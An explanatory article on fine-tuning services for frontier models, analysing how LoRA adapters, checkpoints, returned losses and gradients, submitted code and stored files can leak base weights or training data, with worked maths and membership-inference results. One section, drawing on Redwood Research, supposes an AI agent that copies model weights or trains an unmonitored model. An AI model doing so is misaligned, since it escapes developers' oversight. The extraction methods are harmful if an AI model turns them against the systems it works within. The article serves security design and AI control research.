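# Fine-tuning services for frontier models: what adapters, checkpoints and custom training code expose of the base weights

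## How a fine-tuning service stands between researchers and the weights

A fine-tuning service trains an existing AI model further for users without giving them its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The user sends data and instructions, and the service loads the model, runs the training and returns a result. Companies sell this service to customers who want a model suited to their own work, such as one that writes in a firm's house style. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, could also use it internally, since many of their researchers train models and most don't need a copy. How well the service protects the weights depends on what it returns, because any useful result carries some information about the model.

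### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A large language model produces text by putting its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are learned in training. The model makes predictions on some text, a formula called the loss measures how far those predictions are from the desired ones, and the training algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w (the gradient) is the rate at which the loss L changes with that weight and η scales the size of the step. Developers repeat this step over an enormous body of text.

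A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights at some moment in training. It sometimes includes the optimizer's state, the running totals that the algorithm needs to resume where it stopped. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data or a new objective, usually with far less data and computing than the original training. The base weights are the model's numbers before fine-tuning, and derived weights are those that fine-tuning produces. Derived weights can be a checkpoint as large as the original or a LoRA adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that modifies the model when loaded with it.

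The case for guarding the base weights is that a single file holds the result of very expensive training. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft, the research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief needs only to know the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the file, and to have the computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

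A thief who takes the weights also escapes the developer's control for good, because the developer cannot invalidate a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. While a model stays closed, its developer can update it, restrict it, withdraw it and see who uses it for what. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* contrasts this with a published model, which anyone can adapt and pass on and which "cannot be recalled". The same is true of a stolen file that has begun to circulate. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

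### A job that opens the file and a job that sends a request

In the older way of working, a researcher writes a script that loads the weights into memory and trains them, then runs it on a machine that can reach the checkpoint. The best public estimate of how common this is comes from an October 2025 blog post, *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them. Redwood's "informed guess" is that 90% of the researchers at frontier developers whose work involves fine-tuning do it this way. Redwood is well connected, but it is an outsider to these companies.

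A script that can load the weights can also save them. It can write a copy to the machine's disk, and the researcher can then move that copy elsewhere, in pieces if necessary, among the other very large files that machine-learning work produces. The researcher can also train and run the copy with no one logging what it does.

A fine-tuning service moves permission to read the weights file from the researcher's account to its own. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for attackers. An attacker with direct access to the parameters can read and edit them, while one using a fine-tuning interface can only upload data and observe outputs. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) similarly describes commercial services as letting customers update a model without accessing its parameters, but warns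 that such interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because customers can train away the safeguards. Keeping the base weights perfectly secret would not solve that problem, which concerns the tuned model's behaviour.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants a frontier model that writes better database queries. She prepares a file of examples, each pairing a question with the query she wants. Then she writes a job description that gives the name of the base model, the location of her data, the number of passes over it and the kind of result she wants. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the same order for paying customers, who prepare a dataset and then create a tuning job from a web console or a program. The researcher needs to give only the base model's name, not the location of its weights file,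 which her account could not open anyway.

The front end of the service receives the job, checks who the researcher is and whether she may tune this model, and puts the job in a queue. It does not need to read any weights. In *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), a computing centre describes a design with this split, in which the front end runs on one platform and passes jobs through a programming interface to a separate batch system that does the training. The centre gave practical reasons, including the difficulty of debugging communication between processors and the wish to offer newcomers a one-click service. It did not cite secrecy, but a security team would want the same separation.

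When the job's turn comes, a worker process starts under the service's own account, which can fetch and decrypt the base weights. The process loads them into the processors' memory, reads the researcher's examples and repeats the training step, logging the loss. At the end it saves an adapter or a full checkpoint in the service's storage.

The service may then send the researcher the artifact itself, or only a handle, which is a name she can use to run the tuned model or continue training it without receiving the file. In either case she will probably also get the loss values and some sample outputs, because she needs them to tell whether the training worked.

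Tinker, the service that prompted Redwood Research's post, splits this sequence into smaller steps. Its maker, the AI company Thinking Machines, lets the user create an adapter on the company's server, send inputs with a loss she chooses, have the server compute gradients and apply them to the adapter, sample text from the result, and download the adapter. She controls the order of these calls, so she can build most of the usual training methods from them, whereas earlier services took her data and applied their own algorithm. Tinker is good evidence that researchers can work through such an interface. It doesn't show whether the interface would keep a model's weights secret, because it fine-tunes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

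### Where information about the base can leave

The walk-through contains four places at which something about the base weights can get out.

A fine-tuning service exposes the base model most obviously when it returns weights derived from it. How much of the base model the returned file contains depends heavily on its format. A full checkpoint after light fine-tuning is very nearly the base model, because each training step changes each weight only slightly. An adapter is a much smaller file that contains only changes to the model.

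The numbers a service returns are harder to judge. They include loss values, logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens), gradients, and activations (the intermediate results inside the model). All of these depend on the weights, so a user who collects enough of them may be able to work backwards to the weights. In the comments on the copy of *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* at the forum LessWrong, one participant estimated that a million activations of 10,000 numbers each, enough to train a simple detector on the model's internal states, come to 20 gigabytes. Another suspected that a very large number of activations might reveal some of the weights, though only with great difficulty, and neither participant had tried it.

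Submitted code is a third way for the weights to leak. Some research needs a loss function, reward function or whole training loop that the service does not offer, and the obvious solution is to let researchers submit their own. If that code runs in the same process as the weights, it can read them and leak them through any output. In RAND's example, a function that returns one weight by its position looks harmless, but someone who calls it often enough gets the whole model. RAND gives the same warning about letting an engineer run the model with an arbitrary loss function and see the result. According to the LessWrong discussion, one of Tinker's main merits is that it does not run users' code on the machine with the weights, which "makes security much easier". A participant there described a compromise in which the server translates submitted code into a short list of permitted operations,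 but conceded that this still gives an attacker much more to work with than accepting no code.

The file a fine-tuning job produces stays in storage after the job ends, perhaps under looser rules than the base weights, and someone else may fetch it later. It is easy to overlook because nothing leaves the service when the job ends. A team that runs a hundred jobs a week and keeps a full checkpoint from each makes a hundred near-copies of the model every week. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get round a security system, and observes that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive defences. A service that returns only a handle, rather than weights, still has to protect the stored file.

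### Whom the design guards against

A dishonest employee has a valid account and knows where things are. He may have been bribed, blackmailed or planted, all of which RAND lists as methods of attack. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A fine-tuning service limits such an employee to taking what it returns to him or what he can reach in its storage.

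A computer system cannot tell a thief with stolen credentials from the employee they belong to, so restrictions on employees also apply to the thief. RAND gives this as an argument for measures against insiders. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, lists similar dangers when outside evaluators test closed models. These include model theft, credential compromise and accidental exposure. For example, a well-meaning researcher who copies a checkpoint to a more convenient server gives thieves another target.

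The newest case is an AI agent, a language-model program that writes code and submits training jobs with little supervision. An attacker may have taken it over, for example by planting instructions in text it reads, or it may pursue goals its developer never intended. Redwood Research argues that the reasoning about human insiders also applies to such agents. An agent whose scripts have direct access to the weights could copy them out, or train and run an unmonitored version of the model. An agent that can only send requests to a service can do neither unless it breaks into the service.

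Redwood Research acknowledges that attackers could still break in, but argues that the servers behind an interface are far easier to defend than weights that researchers already have in hand. This seems right as long as the interface is narrow. Redwood also notes that research on a model's internal workings often needs the weights themselves, and that the back-and-forth over the network may waste computing time, though a service can recover some of that time by training several users' adapters on one loaded copy of the base model. It estimates that most research at frontier companies could go through such an interface, and that the change would be worth making even if a tenth of researchers kept direct access. Redwood discloses in its post that it received early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports.

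People in the field usually place such measures on RAND's scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which ranks systems by the strongest attacker they can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional criminals who attack opportunistically. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the few most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought no organisation could yet withstand the SL5 operations.

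A fine-tuning service belongs to SL3, the first of RAND's security levels to address insiders. At that level RAND forbids even authorised staff to read the weights directly and has them work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, fail this requirement. The levels are a synthesis of expert opinion, and RAND does not offer them as a compliance standard. Its experts disagreed in particular over how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface eases much of this disagreement, because researchers who lose access to the weights can continue to work.

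### What developers have made public

There is very little public information about the fine-tuning services inside frontier companies. No frontier developer appears to have published its own account of which programs may read the base weights, what a fine-tuning job returns and where the results are kept. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff at such companies, eight of them in information security, but it published recommendations rather than descriptions of anyone's system. Redwood Research's post ends with its author admitting that he had not known such a good design existed, although many people at AI companies had. The computing centre behind *Beyond Pre-Training* has disclosed more about its service than the frontier developers have about theirs. Any description of the internal services is therefore an inference from commercial products, security guidance and research papers.

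Commercial services are better documented, though what they offer has changed within the past year. In its November 2025 survey of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found three that sold fine-tuning of closed models. Anthropic offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI offered it for three versions of GPT-4.1, and offered fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (training on scores instead of worked examples) for o4-mini. Google offered it for models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was the only one of the three to sell fine-tuning of the model that the survey treated as its flagship.

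*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that Mistral, a French developer outside the survey, has run its own fine-tuning service since June 2024. The paper still lists Anthropic's service as hosted by a partner. Partner hosting raises the question of whose account reads the base weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark does not allow third-party services to access them.

Google seems to be extending fine-tuning to more models, but unevenly. *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), from the news aggregator StreamingMeme, reported in June that Google's fine-tuning documentation now included Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same month, a customer posted an *Allowlist request* on Google's developer forum, writing that his console showed only the 2.5 models as tunable and asking for permission to tune 3.1 Flash-Lite.

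OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4.1 is on 14 January 2027.

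## What a LoRA adapter contains

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base weights unchanged and trains only an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021) because every fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 was as large as the original, which has 175 billion weights. A fine-tuning service can give a researcher the adapter and keep the base, but whether that protects the base weights depends on what the adapter contains after training.

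### The formula and the size of the file

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W0 and passes on the result, h = W0x. With LoRA, the layer uses a modified matrix instead:

W' = W0 + sBA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W0. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k. The scale s is a fixed number, normally α/r for some constant α. Dividing by r keeps early training about the same whatever the rank.

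Hu and colleagues initialized A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. They hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has a low rank, so two thin matrices can express it.

A square matrix of width 8,192 has 67,108,864 entries. At rank 32, B and A have 262,144 entries each, or 524,288 together, which is 0.78% of the matrix. For any square matrix of width d, the ratio at rank r is 2r/d, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Llama 2 7B, where one layer has 45,088,768 parameters and a rank-4 adapter for that layer has 60,416. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, and their adapter file was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

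Adapters can be large, however. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from September 2025, includes a rank-256 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. The adapter has about 700 million parameters, nearly 9% as many as the model. A service that relies on a cap on outgoing data therefore also has to limit the rank and the number of adapted layers.

These ratios also limit how much of a base weight matrix an adapter could hold. Ordinary training doesn't copy any of the base weights into the adapter, but if someone managed to fill a rank-32 adapter with them at their original precision, it would hold at most 1/128 of the matrix.

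### How training fills the two matrices

For each token in the training data, the algorithm computes how the loss would change with each entry of the layer's output h. These d numbers form the error signal, e. The weight in row i and column j of W0 multiplies the j-th entry of x and adds the result to the i-th entry of h, so its gradient is e_i × x_j. Summing these products over all the tokens in a batch gives the full gradient, G = Σ exᵀ, a table of the same shape as W0. (The raised T means swapping rows and columns.) Full fine-tuning would subtract a small multiple of G from W0.

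With LoRA the output is h = W0x + sBAx, and only B and A can change. B receives the short list Ax as its input, and the layer multiplies B's output by s. Its gradient is therefore Σ s·e(Ax)ᵀ, which simplifies to

∂L/∂B = sGAᵀ.

A receives x itself, and the error signal that reaches A's output is sBᵀe, so

∂L/∂A = sBᵀG.

B starts at zero, which makes A's gradient zero, so the first step changes only B, to −ηsGAᵀ, where η is the step size. From the second step on, both change. Under plain gradient descent, every column of B is a weighted sum of error signals, and every row of A is its random starting row plus a weighted sum of activations, the layer's inputs x. W0 never enters either formula directly, so no training step could write one of its entries into the file.

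A small example shows what the file holds. Let W0 have the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), and let the input be (1, 2), so that the output is (5, 12). If the target output is (4, 12) and the loss is half the squared distance, the error signal is (1, 0). If A starts as (0.5, 0.25), with s = 1 and η = 0.1, then after one step B is (−0.1, 0). The adapter consists of −0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.25, and contains none of the four base weights. But anyone who also knew the input and the target could work back to the output and learn that the first weight in the first row plus twice the second equals 5. This gives one equation with two unknowns, and another training example could supply a second equation. In a real model this is much harder, because the researcher sees neither the inputs to an inner layer nor any target for its output.

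The adapter therefore holds traces of the base model. The activations and error signals used to train it both depend on the base weights, because the activations have passed through every earlier layer and the error signals have come back through every later one. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye et al., 2026) describes an adapter as a gradient compressor. While A stays near its random start, sBA is roughly the sum of the gradients that full fine-tuning would have used, projected onto r random directions and expanded again, which loses most of the gradient.

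The traces are clearest near the model's output. The error signal there is, apart from a normalisation step, a weighted sum of rows of the output matrix, which turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible token. If a researcher trained an adapter on the last layer for a single plain gradient step on a single token, every column of B could be a multiple of that sum. A service has good reason to refuse jobs that short. Longer jobs on more data mix many error signals, which makes each one harder to pick out.

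The argument also requires the loss to depend on the weights only through the model's outputs. If a job penalised the size of the modified matrix W0 + sBA, the gradient for B would contain a multiple of W0Aᵀ, a projection of the base weights, and someone who knew A could start solving for W0. Weight decay, the usual penalty of this kind, does not expose W0 this way as LoRA training applies it, because it shrinks only the adapter's own entries. The argument also fails for some LoRA variants, which initialise B and A from pieces of the base weights.

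In practice, training mostly uses the Adam optimizer, which breaks the exact relation between the adapter and the gradients. Adam divides each entry's step by a running estimate of that entry's usual gradient size. At the first step, every entry of B with a non-zero gradient moves by about η whatever the gradient's size, so B holds little more than a pattern of plus and minus signs. After many steps, the columns of B are no longer weighted sums of error signals, and the formulas above become a rough guide. This blocks the most direct way to recover the errors from the file, but Adam was never meant as protection, and the adapter still depends on the same gradients.

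None of this proves that a large collection of adapters from one base model would be safe. Counting parameters shows only that far fewer than 128 rank-32 adapters cannot determine a matrix of width 8,192, and a team that runs several hundred jobs would soon hold more adapter parameters than the base matrix has entries. An attacker with that many adapters would face equations that each involve many layers, in which Adam has scrambled the simple relations and most of the inputs are unknown. Solving them looks very hard, but that is a judgement about difficulty, not a limit established by counting. Recovering the base weights from a merged checkpoint is much simpler, because anyone who also has the adapter can subtract sBA to get W0.

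### What the file is worth to a thief

An adapter cannot produce text without its base model, because it holds only corrections to that model's calculations. Hu and colleagues point out that a 35-megabyte GPT-3 adapter still needs the 350-gigabyte model to run. However, the shapes of B and A show how wide the model's layers are, and the file normally shows which layers the job adapted. Anyone who has the file could therefore learn part of an architecture that the developer keeps secret.

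Anyone who has the base weights can add the adapter to them and get the complete fine-tuned model with almost no work. A thief who stole the base weights earlier can do this, and anyone can do it if the base is an open-weight model. If a service lets a researcher run the base with an adapter of her choice, she is in nearly the same position.

An adapter's file size is a poor guide to how much it changes the model. When Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million numbers, or 6 megabytes at two bytes each. In a larger experiment on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, training adapters of different ranks produced reasoning behaviors such as backtracking and self-checking, much as full fine-tuning did.

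An adapter can also remove safeguards. Stanford HAI warns that customers can train away a closed model's safeguards, and LoRA is one way to do that training. A developer would therefore do better to base an adapter's protection on what the fine-tuning job trained the model to do. An adapter that teaches the model to find software vulnerabilities or stops it from refusing dangerous requests could need strict protection even though it holds no base weights, especially if the base model has already leaked.

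### What an adapter reveals about its training data

The training data leaves traces too, and researchers have measured them much more directly than those of the base weights. The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Models tend to have lower loss on text they were trained on, so the attacker can start by measuring the loss on that record.

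Some earlier work had suggested that LoRA was safe from this because it changes so few numbers. Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *LoRA-Leak* on adapters for three open models, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They trained each adapter on 10,000 news articles, 10,000 chatbot conversations or 8,000 medical exam questions. They ran fifteen attacks on each one, using 512 records from its training set and 512 from outside it.

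The main idea was to compare a record's loss under the fine-tuned model with its loss under the base model. A low loss after fine-tuning may mean only that the base model already found the text easy to predict, but if the loss dropped a lot between the two models, the record was probably in the training set. The table gives results for Llama 2 after three passes over the data. The score is the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

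| Training data | Loss of the tuned model only | Best attack without the base model | Best attack with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.530 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical questions | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.775 |

An attacker with scores in the 0.7s could not say with confidence that a particular patient was in the data, but these scores are well above chance. Ran and colleagues chose three passes because the models still did well on new text at that point. After ten passes, when the models had badly overfitted, the best attacks scored close to 1.0.

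Ran and colleagues assumed an attacker who has both the adapter and the base model. Someone who steals an adapter for a secret base model can't run these attacks, because he can't compute a loss with the adapter alone. A researcher with ordinary access to the service may be able to, because the attack that did best on Llama 2 uses only the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to each next token. Ran and colleagues excluded attackers with only that access because commercial interfaces did not return suitable numbers, but an internal research service might well return them. In that case, keeping the adapter on the server and giving out only a handle would not protect the training data.

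Of the defences tested, dropout gave the most protection with little loss of quality. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise single records. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the best attack score by as much as 0.154, and the models performed about as well as before. Leaving some matrices out of the adapter also helped. On the news data, adapting only one of the matrices in each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) cut the best attack score from 0.765 to 0.585, with a small loss of quality. Adapting only the attention matrices gave about the same protection, with a score of 0.597, but Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters confined to those matrices learn markedly worse.

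Stronger attacks also now need less compute. The best known ones train many reference models on similar data without the record in question, then compare their scores on that record with the target model's, which takes too much compute for large models. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one training run. The attacker fine-tunes a single adapter on similar data, saves snapshots during training, and fits a statistical distribution to them. The attacker can then draw any number of new adapters from this distribution, each standing in for a separately trained model. Nguyen and colleagues report that this beat the standard reference-based attacks on models that answer questions about images, in tests using business invoices and medical scans. The attacker needs the base model and some data like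 the victim's. A researcher could train the reference adapter through a fine-tuning service, but the service would also have to run the adapters she drew.

Fine-tuned weights can reveal the mixture of data used in training, as well as single records. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this mixture using only the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and some sample texts of each type. It constructs 15 models along the straight line between the base and the tuned model. For each one, it measures how far each type of text would push the weights towards the tuned model, on the reasoning that the types most common in the training data should push hardest. A small neural network, trained on models with known mixtures, converts these measurements into proportions.

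Huang and colleagues tested this method on BERT and GPT-2 small, two language models that are tiny by present standards. They took four datasets with between 3 and 10 classes of text, such as news topics or review ratings, and made 40 different mixtures of each. On average, the estimated share of a class was off by 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2. By comparison, guessing equal shares gives an error of 0.154, and adding up the results of a simple membership test gives 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2. The method therefore improved a little on what an attacker could already do, but was still fairly inaccurate for GPT-2.

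These experiments did not use LoRA, but anyone who holds an adapter and its base model can add them together to get the inputs the method needs. It is unknown whether the method works on adapters, or on frontier models trained in several rounds on dozens of kinds of data. If it worked on adapters, a rival who had the base model could learn what a developer's specialised adapters were for, which may be sensitive even when no single training record is.

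### Whether adapters can replace full fine-tuning

A service that returned only adapters would be useful to researchers only if LoRA works about as well as training all the weights. The evidence on this was mixed for years. In 2024, Mao and colleagues wrote that LoRA did worse than full training on difficult tasks such as mathematics and code, and attributed this to the update's low rank, which limits how much new knowledge it can hold.

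*LoRA Without Regret* is the main evidence on the other side. Thinking Machines Lab compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on open Llama and Qwen models, and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets of the size developers typically use for post-training, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would have made LoRA look worse than it is.

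Thinking Machines Lab explains the results by capacity. Earlier research had found that a neural network can store about two bits per weight, and memorising a text dataset takes at most about one bit per token. A rank-32 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 90 million numbers, so it has room for about 175 million tokens. Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because the usual algorithms learn roughly one bit from each attempt at a problem. One of the mathematics experiments used 320,000 attempts, which supplied about 320,000 bits to a rank-1 adapter of 3 million numbers. These estimates are very rough, but they fit the finding that rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning and not for large supervised datasets.

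LoRA matches full fine-tuning only under certain conditions. The adapter has to cover the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights, whereas Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank did not help. It also did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter, as in anything resembling the original training.

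The company has an interest in the result, since its product Tinker trains adapters. Others have supported it, though most have a similar interest. Baseten (2025), which sells services for running and training models, repeated the comparison on writing up clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind by then. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation of its training software, explains how to reproduce the experiments. The main lesson that kalomaze, a pseudonymous practitioner, draws in *RL Learning with LoRA* is that LoRA's limits depend on how dense the learning signal is, which agrees with the capacity argument.

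Academic work from 2026 is more cautious. He and colleagues still describe LoRA as often trailing full fine-tuning on complex tasks. They add that LoRA keeps a model closer to what it knew before, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that LoRA trails on hard programming and mathematics. It also compares ordinary LoRA with nine improved variants on models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights. Once the learning rate was tuned for each method, all ten ended within 1 to 2 percentage points of one another. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants that Lee and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate at all. Some older reports of a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may have the same flaw, though Lee and colleagues did not test that.

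The result also matters for security, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Several of the nine variants initialize the adapter from parts of the base weights, which a fine-tuning service wants to avoid. If ordinary LoRA performs about as well, researchers lose little when the service offers only adapters that start with B at zero.

The evidence supports a service that trains only adapters for most reinforcement learning and for supervised training on small and medium datasets. The clearest exception is continued training on very large amounts of new text, for which the service would have to train all the weights and could keep the resulting checkpoint in its own storage. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most a few tens of billions of weights, so a frontier developer would need to repeat the comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning on its own models.

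## Adapter formats that carry parts of the base model

An ordinary LoRA file contains no base weights because training starts with B at zero and A random. Several newer methods start from pieces of W0 instead, which can speed up training. Their files have the same two matrices under the same names, but some contain exact pieces of the base model.

### Starting from the largest components

These methods mostly rely on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components ordered from largest to smallest. Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u and a size σ. It measures how far the layer's input points along v, multiplies the result by σ and outputs that much of u. The full sum is W0 = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with up to 8,192 terms for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. The first r terms add up to the closest rank-r approximation to W0, so an adapter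 that holds them contains the best partial copy of W0 possible at that rank.

The best-known scheme of this kind is *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024), which puts the top r components into the adapter by setting each column of B to √σ·u and each row of A to √σ·vᵀ. The product of these starting matrices, B0A0, is the sum of the top r components. The rest of the matrix, W0 − B0A0, stays frozen. The layer adds the two parts together, so training still begins from exactly the base model's behaviour.

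Suppose a base matrix W0 has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), so its two components have sizes 10 and 1. At rank 1 the adapter starts with the larger component, so B0 and A0 are both (3.162, 0), because 3.162 squared is about 10. Anyone who opened the file at that point could multiply B0 and A0 to recover the largest weight in W0. If training then moves B to (3.2, 0.1) and A to (3.1, 0.2), their product has the rows (9.92, 0.64) and (0.31, 0.02), and its first entry is still within 1% of the base weight.

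### What the saved file holds

The trained matrices, B1 and A1, are awkward to share because the base model already contains the top components, so adding B1A1 to it would count them twice. Meng and colleagues therefore recommend saving only the change, B1A1 − B0A0, as an ordinary adapter of rank 2r. They form its two matrices by placing B0 beside B1 and −A0 below A1.

This conversion keeps the starting matrices in the file, unchanged except for a sign. In the example, the new B has the columns (3.2, 0.1) and (3.162, 0), and the new A has the rows (3.1, 0.2) and (−3.162, 0). Multiplying the second column by the second row and reversing the sign gives the top component, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 10. The converted file therefore contains this component exactly, while the trained matrices alone would have given only an approximation.

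PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used library for training adapters, can apply the conversion when saving adapters trained with PiSSA or OLoRA, a related scheme. BenjaminBossan (2024), one of its maintainers, noted that the conversion changes the shapes of the matrices, so the library also has to correct the rank in the saved settings.

A service could try to hide the starting matrices by multiplying out the change and factoring the result again. In the example, the change has the rows (−0.08, 0.64) and (0.31, 0.02), and the number 10 no longer appears. But at rank 32 the change spans up to 64 output directions, and the base matrix's top 32 lie within that span. One adapter isn't enough to locate them, but every PiSSA job on the same base model at the same rank starts from the same components, so two adapters trained on different data should share those 32 directions and few others. Someone with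 both files could look for the overlap.

Once he has the directions, he can work out the sizes too. B1A1 has rank r, so adding the right starting component back to the change must produce a matrix of rank r. In the example, he needs the σ for which the rows (σ − 0.08, 0.64) and (0.31, 0.02) are multiples of each other, so (σ − 0.08) × 0.02 = 0.64 × 0.31 and σ = 10. The method is fragile because it divides by the smallest number in the change. If rounding turned 0.02 into 0.021, he would get about 9.5. Jobs on similar data would also share directions unrelated to the starting point. How well the attack would work on real adapters is an open question, but refactoring clearly doesn't remove the information.

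The share of a matrix held by its top components seems to vary widely. Meng and colleagues measured this indirectly through quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits. They kept the top 128 components at full precision in the adapter, stored the rest at four bits per number, and compared the rounding error with that of storing the whole matrix at four bits. In Llama 3 70B this cut the error by 13.0% on average, but by 36.6% for one kind of attention matrix and only 3.8% for one kind of feed-forward matrix. These reductions don't translate directly into the share of the matrix that the top components hold.

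A thief with only the top 128 components of each matrix would probably not have a usable model. A researcher who could choose the starting components would be a bigger problem. Meng and colleagues tried starting from the middle and smallest components as well as the largest. *HD-PiSSA* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives each processor a different block of components, though it then updates the full weights and so produces a full-size model. If a service let researchers pick the block and saved converted adapters, 64 jobs at rank 128 would cover every component of a matrix 8,192 wide, and the 64 files together would contain the whole matrix.

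### What other formats take from the base

Lee and colleagues describe the starting values of several rival schemes. MiLoRA uses the smallest components of W0, so in the example its adapter would start with the 1 and leave the 10 frozen. OLoRA splits W0 into QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular to one another and R has only zeros below its diagonal. B starts as the first r columns of Q and A as the first r rows of R. Because of those zeros, the first r columns of BA exactly match those of W0. At rank 32, a file containing OLoRA's starting matrices would reveal 262,144 weights of an 8,192-wide matrix.

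Some schemes mix the base weights with data. *TaRA* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes CorDA as weighting W0 by the layer's typical inputs before taking the top components. LoRA-GA starts from the main directions of a full gradient, so its file contains no entries of W0 but carries a much clearer trace of that gradient than an ordinary LoRA file.

Other formats copy directions from the base weights without their sizes. In MiCA, which Hugging Face's LoRA documentation describes, B consists of the output directions of the smallest components of W0. B stays frozen while A trains from zero, so the saved B is an exact copy of those directions. *TLoRA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead fills A with input directions computed from W0 and the layer's typical inputs, freezes it, and trains B from zero. It also sets each layer's rank by the layer's importance, so the matrix shapes in its files vary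 between layers. Using only TLoRA's starting values, with the same rank for every layer, would produce a file with the same layout as an ordinary LoRA file.

LoRA-XS freezes two matrices built from the top singular components of the base weight matrix W0 and trains only a small r × r matrix between them. If the software saves all three matrices, the adapter file contains those components. Saving only the small matrix is harmless, since anyone loading it needs W0 to rebuild the other two.

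DoRA trains the direction and the magnitude of the weights separately. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* shows that the library stores the magnitudes as an extra vector in the adapter, which starts as the lengths of W0's rows or columns, depending on the implementation. Each length condenses 8,192 entries into one number, so the vector reveals the general scale of the weights and very little else. DoRA also rescales W0 + BA by its own length. If training passes gradients through that rescaling, the gradient for B includes a multiple of W0Aᵀ, as it would with a penalty on the size of the modified matrix. Software that treats the length as a constant avoids this problem, and a service would have to check that its software does.

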